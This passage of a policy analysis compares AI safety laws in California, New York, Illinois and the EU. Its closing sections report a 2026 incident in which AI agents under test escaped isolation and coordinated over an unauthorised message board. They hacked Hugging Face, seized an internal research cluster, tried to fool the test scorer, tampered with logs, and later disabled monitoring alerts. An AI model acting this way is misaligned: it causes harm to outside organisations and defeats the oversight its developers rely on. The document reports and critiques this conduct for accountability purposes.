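OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and argued, as it had in the system card, that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

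The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI somewhat weakens its own defence in the introduction to its system card, where it advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This doesn't prove long-range autonomy, since OpenAI also says users can steer the model as it works. But it makes the lack of autonomy less obvious, and OpenAI was relying on tests that it considered only a substitute for a proper measurement.

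If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI's sincerity probably wouldn't excuse the breach, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. If the explanation in the system card changed the rule rather than clarifying it, OpenAI also had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

Nolan reported that fines could reach millions of dollars if an investigation confirmed the allegations. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself, so no court will decide what the framework required unless the attorney general acts. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over break-ins by its AI agents, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

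OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require companies to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents, such as getting past a third party's security controls. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The request came a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

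The proposal addresses a gap in SB 53, which doesn't explicitly require a company to watch for such behaviour while training or testing a model. Even under the proposal, the company might have no duty to report what it found unless legislators also widened the definition of a critical safety incident.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extra requirements could protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepted that OpenAI's new safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI says the safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller company might not be able to afford them. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it asked Newsom for fewer state requirements. The concern would be serious if California extended the rules to start-ups, but SB 53's heaviest duties currently apply only to large developers.

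### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and make unredacted safety protocols available to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It left out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

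Much of the New York State Senate's final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's law almost word for word. It has the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and four kinds of incident. The most visible difference is that a company has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that finds strong signs of an incident on Monday therefore can't wait to report it until its investigators finish the following week.

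California requires a company to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each of ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The subjects are the same, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two laws' framework requirements as identical, but New York's wording may give the state a better argument against a company that writes only generalities.

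New York is also setting up an office that can make rules to implement its act, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports. The new office is within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. It can consider requiring further reports or publications, including information after an incident. If frameworks turn out to be too vague, the office may be able to ask for more without waiting for the legislature.

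Large developers must register with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must name their major owners, provide contacts for official questions and pay a share of the office's costs. A company that doesn't register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

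Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits, which New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as the main way in which Illinois goes further than the other two states. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, while Illinois gives auditors until 2028. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the 2030 date was meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

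The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside firm for an audit each year. The firm must have experience using experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

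The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the rules, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

For the first time, someone outside a company will have a legal right to compare its framework with what it did. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, an auditor could have looked at OpenAI's internal records of which safeguards it had applied and why. But the audit covers compliance, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company's thresholds are safe, so a company that promises little and does it can pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial audits, so an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year may hesitate to be harsh.

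| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
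| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes, and employees can sue | None | Yes, but the act creates no right to sue |
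| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A company that operates in all three states will probably follow the strictest version of each rule. It would be awkward to report an incident to New York within three days and to California twelve days later. An Illinois audit will also be available to readers everywhere. However, these benefits will last only while the state laws remain in force.

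### How federal preemption could undo the state laws

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. A valid act of Congress prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore displace part of SB 53 by contract.

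If Congress preempted the three laws completely, no state could use them to fine a company for ignoring its published framework. The frameworks would again be voluntary pledges, though other laws, such as those against deceiving customers, might still impose duties.

The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. Of these measures, a disclosure standard would affect SB 53 most directly, because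 SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. It can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a judge has to agree that the state law is invalid. A federal agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that a communications regulator has power over AI model safety. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

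In October 2026 Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. Colorado passed its law to prevent discrimination when companies use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it might not settle much about SB 53. Challengers to the frontier laws could argue that one state is regulating business nationwide. New York has partly prepared for this argument by limiting its act to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. MultiState suggests that this narrower scope may help the act withstand legal challenges.

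Congress could settle the matter but hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The most ambitious attempt since then is the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The 269-page bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also put existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

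The bill's audit requirements are stricter than those of Illinois, which requires only one audit a year, starting in 2028. In exchange, it would block state rules on AI development for three years, presumably including all three frontier laws. Whether that would be a good trade depends on what the federal auditors could see and what happened when a company failed an audit. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours of its release, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. An AI safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

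The states have offered Congress a less drastic way to reduce duplication, which would let companies report once. California and New York can let a company meet their incident-reporting duties by complying with a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the federal rules require equivalent incident reports and independent audits. In all three states, a company that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal standard also violates state law, so the state can still take enforcement action.

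The elections of November 2026 made preemption without strong federal rules less likely. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber, so a federal law would probably need support from both parties. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. New York's law and the first duties under Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

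## The European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code

Congress could override the three state laws, but not European law. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The act sets binding duties in general terms, and a separate, voluntary code of practice describes in detail one way to meet them. A company that follows the code must disclose much more to a regulator than it does to the public.

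### Binding duties and a voluntary way to meet them

The act's strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Steptoe. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model in this class. There is no revenue test, so a small company with a large enough model has the same basic duties as Google.

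The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

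Article 55 doesn't specify what level of risk is unacceptable or how many days count as undue delay. Much of that detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. The code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for developers of all general-purpose models.

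Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act, at least until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. According to the code, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, whereas a company that met the formal standard would be presumed to comply. Signing can also help a company facing a fine, because the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

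A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55, but must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". For example, it can use its own method of deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it has to persuade officials that the method is good enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the choice as signing the code or complying with its three chapters another way. If he is right, officials will measure companies against the code even if they rejected it.

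Breaking the code is not itself an offence. The Commission could fine a signatory for unsafe practices only if it found that the signatory had broken the act, though a broken commitment would be useful evidence.

### Who signed and who refused

Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. Google signed despite its concern that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

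Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. He had a point about scope, since Article 55 contains nothing like the code's detailed lists of what to report. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta must now find "alternative adequate means", which is far less certain than following the code's detailed text.

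xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the act and the code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. On extreme risk, xAI has therefore made the same commitments as the companies that signed everything. For transparency and copyright, it has to show compliance in some other way, as Meta does for all three chapters.

Mistral never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the code it agreed to give one to the AI Office for any model with systemic risk. It may have done so without the public knowing, because the code doesn't always require a company to publish even a summary.

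### The risks and the decision to release

Unlike the Seoul pledge, the code doesn't let each company decide whether to count loss of control. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
2. loss of control;
3. large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

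The code lists ways people might lose control of a model, including deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and creating or improving other AI systems by itself. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

In its safety framework, a signatory divides each of the four risks into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory describes the safeguards each tier needs and estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

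For example, a company might define three tiers for self-replication. Models in the lowest tier can't copy themselves to outside computers, those in the middle tier can with human help, and those in the highest can on their own. If its best model is in the middle tier, the company must already have described the safeguards for the highest tier and estimated when it will need them. It must also leave a safety margin, because a model might do worse in tests than in real use, or might improve after the tests.

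Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead. They must also restrict, withhold or withdraw the model where necessary.

This rule has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic signed the code in 2025 and later dropped its own general promise to pause, but its commitment under the code still applies to models it offers in Europe. However, Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable and could try to include competitors' behaviour in its criteria. It would then have to justify those criteria to the AI Office, which can disagree.

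The code's security rules are also broader than the ASL-3 standard, whose protections against insiders Anthropic had relaxed two months earlier. A company's security goal must cover insider threats, including senior managers, people planted by industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. It must also cover outside criminals, described as a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

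Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model. They assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it, including any breaches and the reasons for them. Companies do this review themselves, whereas Illinois will require an outside auditor.

### The model report and outside evaluators

Before a signatory releases a model in the EU, it must write a model report for the AI Office. This is much more detailed than the transparency report that California requires. The company has to explain:

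- why it considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail;
- how it decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the results of all relevant tests, and how it ran and scored them;
- the limits of its safeguards;
- how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the regulator can ask for more. The samples make it harder to mislead the regulator with a summary. If a company reports that a model refused to help build a weapon, officials can read some of the exchanges and see whether it refused or just misunderstood the question.

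The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full version up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead with the release. Google took 34 days to publish detailed safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the code, the AI Office would have had the reasoning almost immediately and the full report within about three weeks. The public might still have waited 34 days, because the code sets no deadline for publishing a summary.

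A company must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months. It must update the report sooner if an incident or a change to the model seriously undermines the report's original reasoning.

Signatories need independent outside evaluators to test a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. A company that uses one of these exceptions must explain which one in its report. "Independent" means that the evaluator doesn't depend on the company financially or operationally and is free to reach its own conclusions.

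After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless the model meets the same test of relative safety. The evaluators also get the model's written reasoning, if available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. That version is useful because a filter can hide a dangerous ability that a determined user might still reach.

Companies may not sue or otherwise retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A company still chooses its evaluators, but it must publish its criteria for selecting those who get access after a model's release.

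### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The code turns "without undue delay" into four deadlines, depending on the harm. Each is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
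| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has to report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code probably requires a company to report a serious break-in by an AI agent within five days, even if nobody is hurt. California's and New York's laws may not require a report in that case.

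### What the public sees

The AI Office gets far more information than the public does.

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of approval | A summary, but only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | Full text, apart from any redactions that national security law requires | A summary, on the same condition |
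| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days | Nothing |
| Details of the model's design and tests | On request | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | Published | Published |

The last row is a binding duty for all general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The other rows come from the code. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information from public summaries, along with details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, including trade secrets.

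The code and California's law work better together than either does alone. The public can read the framework and transparency report that California's law requires, and European officials can compare them with the fuller account they receive under the code. But the public can't tell whether the officials are doing this well.

OpenAI, for example, had signed the code, so it presumably gave the AI Office a detailed explanation of why GPT-5.3-Codex was safe to release. European officials may therefore know much more about that decision than the watchdog that complained about it in California.

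### The AI Office's powers

Developers have had to follow the act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out its four main powers:

- It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model, or have someone else do so, and demand the access this requires (Article 92).
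- It can order a company to comply, reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it (Article 93).
- It can fine the company (Article 101).

Before the Commission issues an order, it usually holds a formal dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable without new legislation.

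The Commission calls its informal technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions aren't enough. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people just before those powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Its staff have to understand long reports from several companies that each have far more engineers.

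*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three new channels through which outsiders can help with enforcement: one for complaints from the public, one for businesses that build on a developer's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. A complaint doesn't oblige the Commission to fine anyone.

Amendments to the act in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not delay any of this, but they postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. Under an older grace period that remains in effect, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

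### How large a fine could be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order.

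For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × $10 billion = $300 million

California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 300 violations to reach the same amount. The European maximum is about eleven days of the company's revenue, while a single Californian penalty is less than an hour of it. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion at a turnover of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's annual rate in November 2026.

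OpenAI's actual maximum fine would be lower for now, because it depends on the previous year's turnover and the company has grown quickly. If the Commission uses turnover from the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, a longer investigation of a fast-growing company would raise the maximum.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because for them it is more than 3% of turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of its turnover, while California's law sets no fine for a company that small.

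These are maximums, and the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate. For the largest companies, its power to withdraw a model from the market may be the greater threat. A company might accept a fine of eleven days' revenue as a cost of doing business, but a European ban on its best model would cost more the longer it lasted.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations,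 and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. Virkkunen said some developers did not receive the August requests because officials had already been in close contact with them.

After several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. By then OpenAI had filed a report on one of the incidents, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier wouldn't say when it had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported in time. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also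 testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as well. The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

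Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The companies could argue that the act does not yet regulate a model under test. The same argument might apply to the code, because the act's definitions override the code's where they conflict.

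However, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, and the code's signatories accept that this includes development before release. The exemption would also be hard to use if the agents ran on a version of a model already on sale. If the companies' reading is right, the act has a serious gap, because a model can escape during testing and cause harm before anyone buys it.

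Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation of either company and no fine or recall under these rules.

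## What was disclosed about the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that, during a test, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. This was the best known of the incidents that the European Commission later asked about. No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the public, but it did so within two days of noticing what the agents were doing. OpenAI took another five weeks to publish some of the most important facts, and others came out only when California sued.

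### Who knew, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without open internet access. They got around both restrictions, and some attacked Hugging Face to do better on the test. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

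Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the account it published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an unauthorised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage | OpenAI's security staff, who did not see the wider significance |
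| From 10 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
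| 28 July | OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used accounts on other services | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI presented a fuller timeline at Black Hat, a security conference | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports | The public |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI and alleged that it had disclosed only some of its incidents | The public |

OpenAI therefore took about nine days to notice the attack and two more to admit responsibility. It might have taken longer without Hugging Face. According to the Black Hat talk, as summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that it had already done so because the attackers had used them. In its written account, OpenAI says only that its investigation made the connection.

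OpenAI's failure to act on the earlier warning is harder to excuse. One of its teams had seen related behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI now says it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

This is a problem for any reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident. If a junior researcher sees something strange in May and a security manager understands it in July, the company can argue that it discovered the incident in July. From 2027, that argument may be harder to make under New York's 72-hour deadline, which can start before a company has confirmed the incident.

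### What OpenAI had to report

The voluntary pledges committed developers to very little on reporting break-ins. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul pledge set a deadline, and OpenAI had said it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body.

California's SB 53 was in force, but it is unclear whether it applied. The only incident that must be reported even if no actual harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is some evidence of deception, since Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents tried to trick the program that scored the test and to tamper with logs.

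If that was enough to require a report, OpenAI had until 3 August, 15 days after the alert on 19 July, to file one with California's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI could argue that fooling an automated scorer is different from deceiving the developer, or that nothing the agents did materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps these reports confidential.

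The European code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have fallen on 25 July, counting from the day OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion. But lawyers disagree about whether the European rules cover models that are being tested, and the Commission had no power to enforce the rules until August.

| Step | What pledges asked for | What law required | What OpenAI did |
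|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the hacked company | Nothing specific | Nothing under SB 53 | Told Hugging Face by 21 July |
| Tell the authorities | Engage with governments "as appropriate" | A report within 15 days in California or 5 days under the European code, if the incident qualified | Later filed a European report on a related incident; any Californian report is confidential |
| Tell the public | Reports on significant new releases | Nothing specific about such a break-in | Made a statement on 21 July |
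| Let outsiders investigate | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Nothing under SB 53 | Invited outside investigators |
| Answer a state subpoena | Nothing specific | A response, on pain of court action | Gave an inadequate response, according to California |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described working with Hugging Face and alerting the maker of a software product whose flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI did not mention telling the police or a regulator. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment two days after the statement.

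OpenAI's first statement was voluntary and went further than the pledges, but OpenAI also had a practical reason to make it. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier and was reconstructing what had happened, so it might have identified the source itself.

### What came out after the first statement

According to the July statement, the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to get the answers from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI said it would share more when it had finished investigating.

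Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI now promised a technical report but gave no date. On 25 July Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, publicly urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

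OpenAI updated its statement three days later. It had originally called the more capable of the models involved "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. OpenAI now described the model as a research prototype that it had never meant to release, and said that it had locked the model away. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI said it was telling the owners of those services directly, but did not name them.

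The August report revised July's explanation that the models were hacking to get the answers. That was true of some of the activity, but most of the agents already had the correct answers, obtained by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face on the assumption that the scoring program would also check how they had solved each problem. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra hacking gained them nothing.

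OpenAI also admitted that it had not used some of its best protections during this test, including automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

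The July statement did not mention that, after attacking Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers, by 19 July. Losing control of its own research computers is a more serious problem for a company than having its agents cheat on a test.

All of this was embarrassing, and OpenAI published it before California announced its investigation. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes disclose far more than the law requires, but weaker evidence of what a company would do if no victim had noticed. The break-in was already public knowledge by late July, so saying nothing more could also have hurt OpenAI.

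OpenAI made some new promises in the same report, one of them unusually specific. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to check whether staff do this. The promise also depends on the alert reaching someone. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

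### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

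They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used the unauthorised message board. California says about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. Cooperation between agents turned out to be central to what happened, though OpenAI's first statement had not mentioned it. An agent that got stuck could ask for help, and others could continue its work. OpenAI says some agents refused to take part and a few tried to stop the others.

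The investigators began about a week before the Black Hat talk, one of them wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They therefore took roughly four weeks from first access to publication, which is fast for an outside inquiry.

OpenAI influenced what the investigators could look at. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI defined 7 to 13 July as the period in scope for the incident. The version on Redwood's site, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives a longer range, starting on 26 June. Neither range includes the warning signs in late May or most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. The public has to rely mainly on what OpenAI chose to publish about those two subjects, which are also the ones on which OpenAI's own conduct is most open to criticism.

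The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. METR obtained a similar right to comment on redactions when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

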